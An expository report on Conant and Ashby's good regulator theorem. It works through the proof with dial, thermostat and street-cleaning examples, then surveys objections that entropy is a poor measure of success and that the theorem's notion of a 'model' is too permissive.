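# The good regulator theorem: objections to it and its information-theoretic reformulations

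## What Conant and Ashby proved

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics about what it takes to control something well. Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois, and W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the main theorists of cybernetics, published it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). The mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" in the 1940s for the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*, an introduction to the 1970 article for a Santa Fe Institute collection, describes today's research on complex systems as reviving and extending Wiener's programme.

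By 1970 people were building models of many systems they wanted to control, such as air traffic over New York, the hormone balance of pregnant sheep, and the flow of money between banks. Modelling seemed optional, and a designer could worry that it was a waste of time. Conant and Ashby set out to show that a regulator has to model the system it regulates. They were as interested in brains as in systems like air traffic. If regulation requires a model, neurophysiologists know in advance that a brain has to model, because it regulates its owner's survival.

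### States, actions and outcomes

A regulator is anything that chooses an action to influence an outcome. Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle of approach, the wind and the light all vary. The system is everything outside the hunter's brain that affects the shot, including the bird and the gun, and S is its state. The action R is what happens in the brain. S and R together produce the outcome Z, which here is a hit or a miss.

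A dial with three positions, 0, 1 and 2, gives a simpler example. The dial starts at 0, and a disturbance turns it S steps, where S is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The regulator observes S and turns the dial R steps further. The dial stops at Z = (S + R) mod 3, the remainder when S + R is divided by 3. If S = 2 and R = 2, the sum is 4 and the dial stops at 1.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. If a regulator responds to S = 1 with R = 2 nine times in ten, then P(R=2|S=1) = 0.9. A policy is the complete rule, possibly random, that a regulator uses to turn its input into an action. In the 1970 setting the input is S itself, so a policy is a table of the probabilities P(R|S), with one row for each state. "Always play 0" and "roll a die and ignore S" are both policies for the dial.

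Conant and Ashby had three ways to say that a regulator succeeds. The outcome might always fall in a set of good outcomes, or its root-mean-square deviation on some scale might be small, or its entropy might be small. They chose entropy because it works even where one can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl. (Whether a low-entropy outcome is a good outcome is a separate matter, with a section of its own below.)

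Entropy is Claude Shannon's measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(Z) = Σ P(z) log₂ (1/P(z)),

with the sum running over all possible outcomes z. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. As Scarlett (2025) shows in *Information Theory*, a variable with n possible values has at most log₂ n bits, and reaches that figure only when all n are equally likely. The state of the dial therefore has log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, which is as uncertain as three positions can be.

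Two further notions concern what an observation reveals. Suppose that the regulator, instead of seeing S, sees a gauge X that shows only whether S is 0. The posterior P(S|X) is the distribution over states that remains once X is known: if the gauge shows "not 0", it gives probability one half each to S = 1 and S = 2. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another, on average:

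I(X;S) = H(S) − H(S|X).

The gauge leaves no uncertainty about S a third of the time and 1 bit the other two thirds, so H(S|X) is 0.667 bits and the gauge provides 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits about S. Mutual information is symmetric, as Weissman (2024) notes in *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*, so S also provides 0.918 bits about the gauge. Conant and Ashby's proof uses neither the posterior nor mutual information. Both became central in later work where the regulator has only partial information about the system.

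### What the paper means by a model

Conant and Ashby found "model" harder to define than "regulation". Their examples ranged from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, with every length about a hundredth of the original, to a model of Switzerland, which may exaggerate the heights, and a subway map, which gets only the connections right. They could find no natural point in this series at which things stop being models, and mathematics didn't supply one either. An isomorphism is a one-to-one match between two structures that preserves how their parts relate, and a homomorphism is a looser match that may merge several parts into one. Outside group theory, where the terms began, each has many competing definitions. Conant and Ashby conceded that one could make almost any assertion of this kind true by adjusting the definitions, and gave their own title as the example.

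They then singled out one case, in which R models S if R is a function of S. This report calls that the mapping sense of "model". They wrote that "the regulator's actions are merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*: a model in the 1970 sense behaves roughly like a coarse-grained version of the thing it models, and a controller would have to behave like its system to predict it. A later section discusses whether being a function of S is enough to make R a model.

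### The theorem and its proof

A regulator is optimal if no other policy gives a lower H(Z). Conant and Ashby proved that in the simplest optimal regulators, R is a deterministic function of S, so R = h(S) for some mapping h.

The proof has two steps. The first, which contains nearly all of the argument, is a lemma that an optimal regulator never randomises between actions that lead to different outcomes. Suppose an optimal regulator did, so that in some state s it sometimes plays r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to z₂. Over all states together, one of these outcomes is at least as probable as the other; call it z₁. Now suppose the regulator plays r₁ slightly more often in state s and r₂ slightly less. P(z₁) rises by some amount Δ, P(z₂) falls by Δ, and the other probabilities don't change. Moving probability from a less probable outcome to a more probable one always lowers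 entropy. For small Δ, the change in H(Z) is about Δ log₂ (P(z₂)/P(z₁)), which is negative when z₁ is more probable than z₂. If they are equally probable, this first-order term is zero, but the shift makes them unequal and the entropy still falls. The new policy has lower entropy, so the original one was not optimal.

In the dial example, a regulator could play 2 when S = 1 and 1 when S = 2, both of which bring the dial to 0, but toss a fair coin between actions 0 and 1 when S = 0. The dial then stops at 0 with probability 5/6 and at 1 with probability 1/6, so its entropy is 0.650 bits. The entropy falls steadily as the coin is weighted towards action 0, and reaches zero when the regulator always plays 0 in that state.

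The second step removes the randomness that the lemma permits. An optimal regulator may still toss a coin between two actions if both lead to the same outcome. Suppose the dial's regulator has a fourth action, action 3, which turns the dial a full three steps and so leaves it exactly where action 0 does. If the regulator tosses a coin between actions 0 and 3 when S = 0, H(Z) is still zero, but the action is no longer a function of S. If the regulator instead always plays the same one of the equivalent actions in each such state, H(Z) stays the same and the regulator becomes a mapping from states to actions.

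Conant and Ashby called this the simplest optimal policy "in an obvious sense". They acknowledged that some regulators that are not models of their systems are just as successful, but called all of those "unnecessarily complex". Simplicity here means only that a regulator makes no unnecessary random choices, regardless of how many parts it has, how much it stores or how long its program is.

### The dial worked through

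The table compares four policies on the original dial, with three actions and S uniform. The last column gives the mutual information between the action and the state.

| Policy | Probability that Z is 0, 1, 2 | H(Z) in bits | I(R;S) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| R random and uniform, ignoring S | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 | 0 |
| R = 0 always | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 | 0 |
| R = −S modulo 3, but a coin toss between 0 and 1 when S = 0 | 5/6, 1/6, 0 | 0.650 | 1.126 |
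| R = −S modulo 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.585 |

The random regulator leaves the dial's position as uncertain as the disturbance made it. The policy R = −S modulo 3 sets R to 0 when S is 0, to 2 when S is 1, and to 1 when S is 2, which cancels the disturbance every time. This policy is a function of S, as the theorem requires.

The rule "R = 0 always" is also a mapping, and it does no better than the die. The theorem shows that the simplest of the best regulators are mappings, but many mappings regulate badly. With three states and three actions there are 27 mappings. Three of them hold the dial still, eighteen leave 0.918 bits of entropy in its position, and six leave the full 1.585 bits. As Conant and Ashby pointed out, the theorem lets anyone looking for the best regulator ignore the infinitely many random policies and search only among the mappings.

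### The assumptions

The distribution P(S) is given and fixed, which matters because the best mapping can depend on it. For example, one state might always lead to outcome A and another to outcome B, whatever the regulator does, while in a third state the regulator can choose between A and B. Entropy is lowest if the regulator chooses whichever outcome is already more common, so a change in the probabilities of the first two states can change the best choice in the third. Conant and Ashby allowed P(S) to drift slowly. The theorem then holds over any period in which P(S) is roughly constant, and the mapping changes from one period to the next.

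Z is a deterministic function of S and R. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that one can always arrange this by counting any leftover randomness as part of S. But the regulator must then be able to observe that randomness too.

That is because the regulator knows S when it chooses R. The proof changes the policy in one state and no others, which is possible only if the regulator can tell the states apart. The paper is not very clear about this. Its early diagrams show a regulator that receives information about the disturbance by some route, but the proof works with P(R|S) and never mentions the regulator's inputs. Conant and Ashby presented this omission as a gain in generality and said that the result also covers feedback arrangements, which are discussed in a later section. Wentworth reads it as quietly replacing one problem with another that is not equivalent.

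The last assumption is that only one distribution of outcomes achieves the minimum entropy. This is false for the dial, because R = −S, R = 1 − S and R = 2 − S, all modulo 3, hold it at 0, 1 and 2 respectively, each with zero entropy. Conant and Ashby said that allowing for such ties would complicate the proof without essentially changing it, and they were right. Both steps of the proof use a single, arbitrarily chosen optimal policy and require no comparison with other optimal policies, so the proof applies to the dial unchanged.

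### The title beside the theorem

The title claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In the abstract, Conant and Ashby narrowed this to regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, which they said "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". They went further in their discussion, writing that success in regulation implies that somebody has built a sufficiently similar model, either on purpose or as a by-product of improving the regulator. Their corollary is that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. They concluded that there could no longer be any question "whether the brain models its environment: it must".

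Conant and Ashby assumed that P(S) and the rule by which S and R produce Z are fixed, and that the regulator sees S. They proved that, among the policies that minimise H(Z), those with no redundant randomness have the form R = h(S).

The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, although the title refers to "every good regulator", a gap that Virgo and colleagues also note. It establishes a mapping rather than an isomorphism, so many states may lead to the same action. It also treats a policy as a table of which actions follow which states, so two regulators with the same table count as the same regulator, whatever goes on inside them. The theorem is therefore a behavioural result, whereas the corollary about the brain is a structural claim, which concerns what a regulator must contain or do internally.

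## Low outcome entropy as the measure of success

Conant and Ashby's theorem ranks regulators by H(Z), the entropy of the outcome. Entropy depends only on how probable the outcomes are, so a thermostat that always keeps a bedroom at 40°C scores the same as one that always keeps it at 25°C. Several critics think this disqualifies low entropy as a definition of good regulation.

### How the target dropped out

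The 1970 paper starts from a definition that does have a target. Conant and Ashby took it from a 1950 work by Sommerhoff, which marks a set G of the possible events as good. A regulator is good if, for every disturbance, its action and the state of the system together produce an event in G. For the hunter, G contains the shots that hit the bird. An airport control tower has to keep events in G despite disturbances such as snow, changing demand and mechanical emergencies. The definition uses no probabilities and allows no exceptions, so a hunter who misses under even one combination of wind and angle isn't a good regulator. Conant and Ashby thought it covered the great majority of accepted cases of regulation.

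They then set it aside in favour of a small H(Z). They observed that when outcomes have a numerical scale, entropy tends to agree with their other alternative, the root-mean-square deviation (the square root of the average squared error), because both are zero when the outcome never varies. They granted that a mathematician could devise examples in which the two measures disagree.

The table shows scores for five thermostats in a room that should be at 25°C, with temperatures rounded to whole degrees.

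| Room temperature | H(Z) in bits | Root-mean-square deviation from 25°C | Share of readings from 20 to 30°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25°C | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Always 40°C | 0 | 15 | 0% |
| 0°C or 50°C, equally often | 1 | 25 | 0% |
| 24, 25 or 26°C, equally often | 1.585 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Any whole degree from −25 to 75°C, equally often | 6.658 | 29.2 | 11% |

By entropy, the room that wanders between 24 and 26°C is worse than the one that alternates between freezing and 50°C. The second row also shows that a constant temperature guarantees zero root-mean-square deviation only from the outcomes' own average, since a constant room can still be 15 degrees from its target.

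Conant and Ashby chose entropy because it needs no numerical scale. That is an advantage over root-mean-square error, but not over the good set. One can sort a catch into wanted and unwanted fish without a scale, and Conant and Ashby pointed out that Sommerhoff's definition doesn't need one. Entropy's advantage over the good set is that the theorist doesn't have to say which outcomes are good.

### Streets full of garbage

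A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagined a town whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator can try to keep them clean, but random factors sometimes make it fail. If it does nothing, the streets are certain to be full of garbage. Doing nothing therefore minimises the entropy of the outcome, and by the theorem's definitions the idle regulator is both "good" and a "model" of its environment.

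The reader worried that the random factors might break the theorem's assumption that S and R fix the outcome. A version with five equally likely states avoids the problem. In four of them, effort gets the street clean. In the fifth the street stays dirty whatever the regulator does, perhaps because the dump is closed. The regulator sees which state it is in, and the state and the action together settle the outcome, as the 1970 proof requires. A regulator that always makes the effort has a clean street with probability 0.8, so

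H(Z) = 0.8 log₂ (1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂ (1/0.2) = 0.722 bits.

If the regulator never cleans, the street is dirty in all five states, so the outcome entropy H(Z) is 0. This is the only way to reach zero, because the street is unavoidably dirty in one state and cleaning it in any other makes a second outcome possible.

The intermediate entropies are odd too. Cleaning in only one of the four states also gives 0.722 bits, because a street that is dirty four times in five is as predictable as one that is clean four times in five. Cleaning in two or three states gives 0.971 bits. If a regulator started idle and learned to clean in one state after another, its entropy would rise from zero to 0.971 bits, then fall only to 0.722.

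Stephen Fowler replied that "good" in the title means good at keeping the output regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed that lower entropy means higher utility. Fowler reads the definition correctly, since the paper explicitly equates successful regulation with minimal H(Z). In a separate exchange with Wentworth, the reader who had raised the example argued that Conant and Ashby should have justified this definition themselves by explaining how it captures what people ordinarily mean by a good regulator.

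The criticism that low entropy does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones holds for the paper's conclusions about the brain. Conant and Ashby describe the brain as a regulator for its owner's survival, and survival is a set of good outcomes in Sommerhoff's sense. If the only outcomes are "alive" and "dead", an animal that always dies has the same zero entropy as one that always lives. Applying the theorem to brains therefore requires restoring the set of good outcomes as the regulator's target.

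In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), Alfred Harwood, who works on the theory of agents, argues more modestly that low entropy is often necessary for achieving a goal, but not sufficient. A thermostat can average 25°C by making every temperature between −25 and 75°C equally likely, as in the last row of the table, but a better one keeps the temperature in a narrow band around 25°C. A commenter had objected that minimising entropy narrows the distribution but "says nothing about where the mean of that distribution should be", and now added that a worse thermostat could hold an equally narrow band around 40°C. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) retells a more extreme example from Daniel Scholten's primer on the theorem, in which a thermostat almost always brings the room to 350°F, a baking temperature.

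Harwood and the commenter are both right, and the word "often" matters. If a regulator reaches a single target outcome almost every time, its outcomes must have low entropy, but this need not hold when the goal is a large set of outcomes. A trawler crew that can sell any of eight species and catches them equally often succeeds every time, even though its outcome entropy is 3 bits.

### Why one state affects the best action in another

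In the garbage example, the idle regulator scores best because there is a fifth state in which nobody can clean the street. Without that state, a regulator that always cleaned would also have an entropy of zero, and the two would tie. Because the street is unavoidably dirty on some days, leaving it dirty on the other days is better by this measure than cleaning it.

This is also why the best mapping can depend on P(S). Suppose there are two equally likely states, and in one of them the regulator can bring about either of two outcomes, a and b. If the other state always leads to a, the regulator should choose a, which gives an entropy of 0 instead of 1 bit. If the other state always leads to b, the regulator should choose b, even though the state in which it has a choice is unchanged.

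Expected utility doesn't behave like this. A utility function u gives each outcome a fixed number, and a policy's expected utility is

E[U] = Σ P(s) Σ P(r|s) u(z(s,r)),

where the outer sum runs over states, the inner one over actions, and z(s,r) is the outcome of action r in state s. Each state contributes its own term, and the regulator can maximise the terms one at a time. If a is worth more than b, it should choose a, whatever happens in the other state. Entropy doesn't split up in this way, because the logarithm applies to the total probability of each outcome, added up over all the states. Two states may each have a perfectly certain outcome and still give a full bit of entropy between them.

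If the regulator controls the outcome in both states, it faces a coordination problem, because the best action in each state depends on what it does in the other. Choosing a in both states is optimal, and so is choosing b in both, but choosing a in one and b in the other gives an outcome entropy of 1 bit.

*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) loses this coupling by restating the problem with a separate set of good actions for each state. It treats entropy minimisation as a special case in which the good actions are those whose outcome has the least entropy. But once the state and the action are fixed, the outcome is certain and its entropy is zero, so every action would count as good. The restatement does work for Sommerhoff's good set and for any fixed utility function. It also shows that the mapping result still holds in those settings. If every state has an action that leads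 to a good outcome, the regulator can pick one such action per state, and its policy is then a function of S.

The theorem's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on entropy, but the lemma behind it does. The lemma rules out randomising between actions with different outcomes, because this would raise H(Z) above its minimum. With a utility function, a regulator can randomise between two equally good outcomes and lose nothing. To reach the same conclusion for utility, one has to treat this randomising as unnecessary complexity, just like randomising between actions with the same outcome.

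The coupling matters most when the regulator has only partial information. Wentworth proved a version of the theorem for that case with expected utility, by optimising separately for each observation, but was unsure whether it also held for entropy. Harwood later proved that it does (see the discussion of partial observation below).

### Turning utility into entropy

Wentworth regards the theorem's use of entropy as a choice rather than a problem. In reply to the garbage example, he explains that the theorem hardly restricts which variable counts as the outcome, so one can try to construct a variable whose entropy is low exactly when expected utility is high.

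The recipe requires a utility U with an upper limit. Subtracting a constant makes U negative everywhere without changing how policies rank. The outcome Z is then a list of coin tosses whose entropy, given U, is −U bits. If U = −2, the list has two fair tosses. If U = −2.9, it has two fair tosses and one biased toss with 0.9 bits of entropy. Lower values of U add more random tosses, and Wentworth concluded that minimising the entropy of Z is equivalent to maximising E[U].

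That isn't quite true. The list is unpredictable partly because the coins are random and partly because nobody knows in advance how many coins there will be. The total is

H(Z) = H(Z|U) + I(U;Z) = −E[U] + I(U;Z).

The last term is the mutual information between the utility and the list, and the recipe leaves it out. If every available policy led to a known utility, the term would be zero and the conversion would be exact. Otherwise the term can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy gives U = −2 for certain, and another gives −1 or −2.9 with equal probability. The second has the higher expected utility, −1.95 against −2. The first policy's list has an entropy of 2 bits. The second's has 2.95 bits, of which 1.95 come from the coins and 1 from the length of the list, which reveals which utility occurred. Minimizing entropy would therefore select the first policy.

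Multiplying U by a large constant k before tossing the coins helps a great deal. The entropy becomes −kE[U] + I(U;Z). The first term grows with k, but the second can't exceed log₂ n bits, where n is the number of possible values of U. In the example, the second policy's advantage from the first term grows to 0.05k bits, while its disadvantage from the second term remains 1 bit. The policies tie at k = 20, and entropy ranks them correctly for any larger k. At k = 100, the entropy is 200 bits for the first policy and 196 for the second.

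The closer the competing policies are in expected utility, the larger k has to be. With finitely many states and actions there are finitely many mappings, so there is a smallest non-zero difference δ between their expected utilities. Any k above (log₂ n)/δ then guarantees that the mapping with the lowest entropy also has the highest expected utility. This holds even when random policies are allowed, because the entropy of a mixture of mappings is at least the average of their entropies. But random policies can have expected utilities arbitrarily close together, so for any k the extra term may still put some pairs of policies in the wrong order. It also breaks ties in favour of the policy whose utility is more predictable. With infinitely many states or actions there may be no smallest difference, and then there may be no k that is large enough.

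Another commenter on Wentworth's post found the missing term and proposed an exact correction. An outcome with probability p(z) already contributes log₂ (1/p(z)) bits of surprise, so the correction removes that many bits from its coin tosses. In the example, each branch of the gamble has probability one half and loses 1 bit, so the total falls from 2.95 to 1.95 bits. But p(z) depends on the regulator's policy, so the rule that generates outcomes would have to change with the policy, whereas in the theorem that rule is fixed. A sufficiently rare outcome would also need a negative number of tosses. The commenter noticed both problems but did not resolve either.

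Even with a large k, the construction doesn't fit the 1970 proof, as Wentworth conceded. The proof requires S and R to determine Z, so the coins must be part of S. It also requires the regulator to see S, and a regulator that sees the coins can exploit them. Suppose two actions both have a utility of −1, and each has its own fair coin. If the regulator picks an action whose coin shows heads whenever there is one, the list shows heads three times in four. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.811 bits, while the expected utility stays the same. The conversion therefore needs a version of the theorem in which part of the system is hidden from the regulator.

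### An exact conversion

Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* gives a conversion with no leftover term, because it measures average description length under a fixed code instead of entropy. It assigns each outcome z a target probability q(z) proportional to 2^u(z), so better outcomes get higher target probabilities. An efficient code for the target distribution uses about log₂(1/q(z)) bits to describe z. With finitely many outcomes, the average description length is −E[u(z)] plus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy with the shortest average description has the highest expected utility.

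This average length is H(Z) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the number of extra bits needed because the code is designed for q rather than for the distribution of outcomes that the regulator produces. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Minimising H(Z) alone leaves out the divergence, which is the part that depends on a target.

In the garbage example, if the target probabilities are 0.9 for a clean street and 0.1 for a dirty one, a clean street takes 0.152 bits to describe and a dirty one takes 3.322. The idle regulator has zero entropy and a divergence of 3.322 bits, for a total of 3.322. The hard-working regulator has an entropy of 0.722 bits and a divergence of 0.064, for a total of 0.786, so it now scores much better than the idle one.

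Daniel Kokotajlo raised a doubt about how far this conversion extends. It can't represent utility functions with no upper limit, such as one that counts paperclips, because a description can't be shorter than zero bits. This problem doesn't arise when there are finitely many outcomes, as in every example here, because there is always a best outcome.

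## The objection that the theorem is trivial or misnamed

Replacing entropy with a better measure of success would not change the theorem's conclusion that R is a function of S. Most critics of the 1970 paper object to calling this a model. Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the theorem might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The mathematician John Baez had trouble finding the theorem in the paper. In a 2016 blog post, quoted in a comment on Wentworth's post, he wrote that he got stuck because Conant and Ashby used basic notation in unusual ways and didn't clearly state their hypotheses or their conclusion. He guessed at the core of the theorem and worked from the guess.

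Critics make four complaints, of unequal strength: the definition of a model is too permissive; the proof assumes the regulator knows S; the result covers only some good regulators; and the abstract claims an isomorphism, but the proof establishes only a mapping.

### Regulators that ignore the system

Suppose that Z = R, so that the outcome is whatever the regulator does. For example, S could be the weather, R the station a radio receives, and Z the station that comes out of the speaker. H(Z) then equals H(R), which is lowest if nobody ever touches the tuning knob. In that case the station is a constant function of the weather, so the radio is a model of the weather in the mapping sense.

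The table compares this case with the dial from the first section, where Z = (S + R) mod 3. There are three equally likely kinds of weather and three stations. All figures are in bits.

| Policy | I(R;S) | H(Z) for the dial | H(Z) for the radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 always | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |
| R = S | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| R = −S modulo 3 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |

All three policies are models of S in the mapping sense. Both problems have 27 mappings, three of which reach zero entropy. In the dial problem, those three carry complete information about S. In the radio problem, they are the three that ignore the weather, and a radio that tracked the weather perfectly would get the worst possible score. The theorem applies to both problems in the same way, so it can't explain why the dial's regulator carries information about its system.

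Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives a similar example from golf. The putter can strike at any angle from 60 to 120 degrees, and the ground slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest regulator always uses one angle, such as 63 degrees. That angle is a constant function of the hole's location, but it doesn't model the hole or anything else. Harwood also thought it unreasonable to call a constant regulator a model.

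A defender could reply that these systems need no regulating, and exclude them by requiring that no constant action is optimal. The simplest optimal regulator then has to respond to S somehow. But this requirement doesn't deal with Wentworth's example, the identity function. A regulator that receives S and outputs it unchanged, as a length of wire can, still counts as a model of the system, however complex the system is.

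Thobani tests a stricter definition of a model, taken from the internal model principle, a family of results in control theory dating from the 1970s. It requires the mapping from the environment to the controller to be one-to-one, which rules out constants. A bicycle's suspension spring meets this definition, because each height of the ground under the front wheel gives the spring a different length. But that length depends only on the ground's current height. The spring doesn't use it to predict anything, and nobody can run the spring ahead of the bicycle to find out what the ground will do next. Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that represent something in the system and that some agent can use.

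Faced with a definition this permissive, one can replace it, give up the concept, or accept that models are far more common than anyone supposed. Conant and Ashby could have accepted that models are so common, since they had found no natural boundary between models and other things. But this would have made their corollary that brains model their environments uninformative. They hoped that a proof would predict "modes of brain operation that the experimenter could seek", and an experimenter would have nothing to look for if even an untouched radio models the weather.

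### The regulator already knows the state

In the first diagram of the 1970 paper, a disturbance D, such as the wind or the angle of the bird, acts on both the system S and the regulator. The proof leaves out D and has the regulator respond directly to S. Wentworth objects that this switches to a different problem.

Whether the two problems are equivalent depends on how much of D the regulator sees. In Conant and Ashby's formal definition, S and R are both functions of D. If the regulator sees all of D, it can work out S, and the rest of D is no use to it because Z depends only on S and R. The lowest possible entropy is then the same in both problems. Wentworth suspects that this is what Conant and Ashby had in mind, and notes that their proof works for it.

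It needs one adjustment, because "unnecessary complexity" now has to cover more than coin tosses. Suppose the dial regulator with the spare action 3, which has the same effect as action 0, also sees a lamp that is red or green. When S = 0, it plays 0 on red and 3 on green. This regulator never randomises, since each input leads to exactly one action, but its action still isn't a function of S. The theorem's conclusion follows only if the pointless response to the lamp also counts as unnecessary complexity.

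If the regulator sees less than S, the two problems come apart. With a gauge that shows only whether S is 0, the best policy for the dial leaves 0.918 bits of entropy, compared with none when S is in full view. The hunter is in this position, because nobody sees every gust of wind, and so is any brain. Wentworth's objection is therefore mostly about presentation where the disturbance is fully visible, and about substance in the cases that Conant and Ashby cared about most. (The next section covers versions of the theorem for regulators with partial information.)

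There is another problem even where the diagrams agree. A policy of the form P(R|S) already makes the action depend only on S and chance, and the proof just removes the chance. A reader of the title would expect to learn that a good regulator has to find out about its system, but the proof assumes that the regulator has the system's state from the start.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a condition that makes this objection precise. They call a network's world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract the same information from the raw input. In the 1970 proof the raw input is S itself, so any simple feature of S found inside the regulator would already be in the input, and nothing could count as learned. Li and colleagues also doubt that the theorem is much use for neural networks, because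 it relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

### Not every good regulator

Virgo and colleagues credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing earlier that the title refers to "every" good regulator, while the theorem covers only the simplest optimal ones. Thobani reads the proof as showing only that if a system has a good regulator, it has at least one whose action is a function of S.

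The proof's lemma also shows that under any optimal regulator, each state leads to a single outcome. If different actions in the same state always have different outcomes, as on the original three-action dial, then an optimal regulator must always take the same action in a given state. Every optimal regulator of such a system is therefore a function of S, and the word "every" is justified as long as "good" means optimal.

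The exceptions arise when two actions have the same effect. In the dial example, this happens only if a spare action is added. In the hunter example, R is whatever happens in the hunter's brain, and countless different brain events end in the same shot. The concession that looks minor for the dial therefore applies to practically every real brain.

The word "good" is also a problem, because the theorem covers only regulators that reach the exact minimum entropy. Suppose a dial regulator cancels the disturbance correctly when S is 1 or 2, but when S is 0 it plays action 0 99% of the time and action 1 the other 1%. The dial stops at 0 in 299 turns out of 300, and its entropy is about 0.032 bits. Most people would call that a good regulator, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the minimum entropy is zero.

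Thobani questions whether the exceptions are "unnecessarily complex", doubting that removing noise always makes a regulator simpler to design. It may take more work to build one that always takes the same action in a given state. Some of the exceptions also fit the word "model" better than the mappings do. A regulator for the four-action dial could record S, list every action that would bring the dial to 0, and pick one at random. It represents both the state and the effects of its actions, but its action isn't a function of S, because when S = 0 it may play either 0 or 3. Harwood suggested that someone "very generous" might call the theorem's condition necessary but not sufficient for modelling in the normal sense, but this regulator shows that it isn't necessary.

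### A mapping is not an isomorphism

Conant and Ashby wrote "isomorphic" in their abstract, but the mapping in the theorem can merge almost all the states. Suppose there are 100 equally likely states and two actions, 0 and 1. In 99 of the states the outcome is the same as the action, and in the last state it is the opposite. A regulator can hold the outcome at 0 by playing 1 in the last state and 0 in the others. No constant action does as well, so the regulator has to respond to the state. But an isomorphism would need 100 different actions, and this regulator's action provides only 0.081 bits about a state with an entropy of 6.644 bits.

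Conant and Ashby knew that states could merge, and in their comments on the theorem they wrote "homo- or isomorphism". Changing one word in the abstract would not fix the problem, however, because a homomorphism has to preserve some structure. Between two groups, it must give the same result whether two elements are combined before or after the mapping. Conant and Ashby also give a version for machines, from Hartmanis and Stearns, in which corresponding states must lead to corresponding next states and outputs whenever the inputs correspond.

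The theorem's S has no such structure. It is a list of states and their probabilities, with no rule for combining states or for which state comes next. A mapping therefore has nothing to preserve, so every function qualifies. On the dial, R = −S happens to preserve addition modulo 3, but R = 1 − S holds the dial just as still, at 1 instead of 0, without preserving addition.

The missing structure matters more than the merging. A tabletop cathedral or a subway map is a model because it keeps some of the relations between the parts of the original.

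Conant and Ashby write the relation between regulator and system as R(i) = h(S(i)), where i is an input common to both. They describe this as essentially the "Black Box" kind of comparison, which covers inputs and outputs but not internal states. By their own classification, then, the theorem concerns only a regulator's behavior.

### Acting as if one knew S

Wentworth restates the theorem as a claim about equivalent behavior. Any optimal regulator without unnecessary noise gives the same actions for the same inputs as one that first reconstructs S from its input and then chooses an action from S alone. This equivalence doesn't require the optimal regulator to reconstruct S itself.

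Suppose a tennis club wants every guest to have a partner. Guests arrive through two doors, S is the total number of guests, and the host can add one club member (R = 1) or none (R = 0). One host counts the guests at each door, adds the counts, and adds a member if the total is odd, as with 37 + 46 = 83. Another host has a lamp, initially off, with a switch at each door that every arriving guest flips. This host adds a member if the lamp is on at the end. Both hosts succeed every time, and R is the same function of S for both, but only the first host ever works out the total.

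One could fairly say that the lamp models whether the number of guests is odd, but here that fact is the same thing as the lamp's action. Any regulator whose action is h(S) has h(S) at its output, and the theorem doesn't require it to have anything more inside.

In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood classes the 1970 theorem, Wentworth's first extension of it and Harwood's own as behavioural rather than structural. All three require only that a regulator's internal structure produce the right behaviour. Researchers on agents want to know whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, and a behavioural theorem can't settle that by itself. Wentworth, too, was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of the system than in black-box behaviour, and went on to look for conditions that force a regulator to store a model (see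 the section on tasks revealed after the observation).

Li and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe without error by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition instead requires an internal state from which a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover some feature of the world. The function must be simple because otherwise one could apply any function to the network's internal state and call the result a model. Conant and Ashby place no such restriction on h.

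Finding the feature inside a system doesn't show that the system uses it, so researchers who study the internal states of networks also change those states to see whether the output changes. In the tennis club, someone could change the first host's written total from 83 to 84. If the host then adds nobody, the total was guiding the decision, which no record of the host's past decisions could establish.

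### What the theorem is good for

Conant and Ashby anticipated the charge that they had picked a convenient definition, but thought that their case was "sufficiently a whole to be worth special statement". A theorem can use a word in a stipulated sense as long as its conclusions keep to that sense, but theirs don't. They tell the designer of an airport's traffic regulator to start by building a model, meaning a model of the flows and other events around the airport, whereas the model in the theorem is a mapping from states to actions.

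Their claim that a designer need only search among the mappings is sound, but the number of mappings grows quickly. With m actions and n states there are mⁿ mappings, which is 27 for the dial but about 95 trillion for five actions and twenty states. If the goal is to maximise a fixed utility function, the designer can choose the best action for each state separately, and in the larger case needs to compare only 100 combinations of state and action. Minimising entropy doesn't generally allow this shortcut, because the best action in one state depends on the actions chosen in the others.

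Calculating the best mapping requires knowing how S and R produce Z and, when entropy is the measure, how often each state occurs. That knowledge is a model in the ordinary sense, but the designer can have it without building it into the regulator. Even the designer can do without it, by trying mappings one by one and keeping whichever gives the steadiest outcome.

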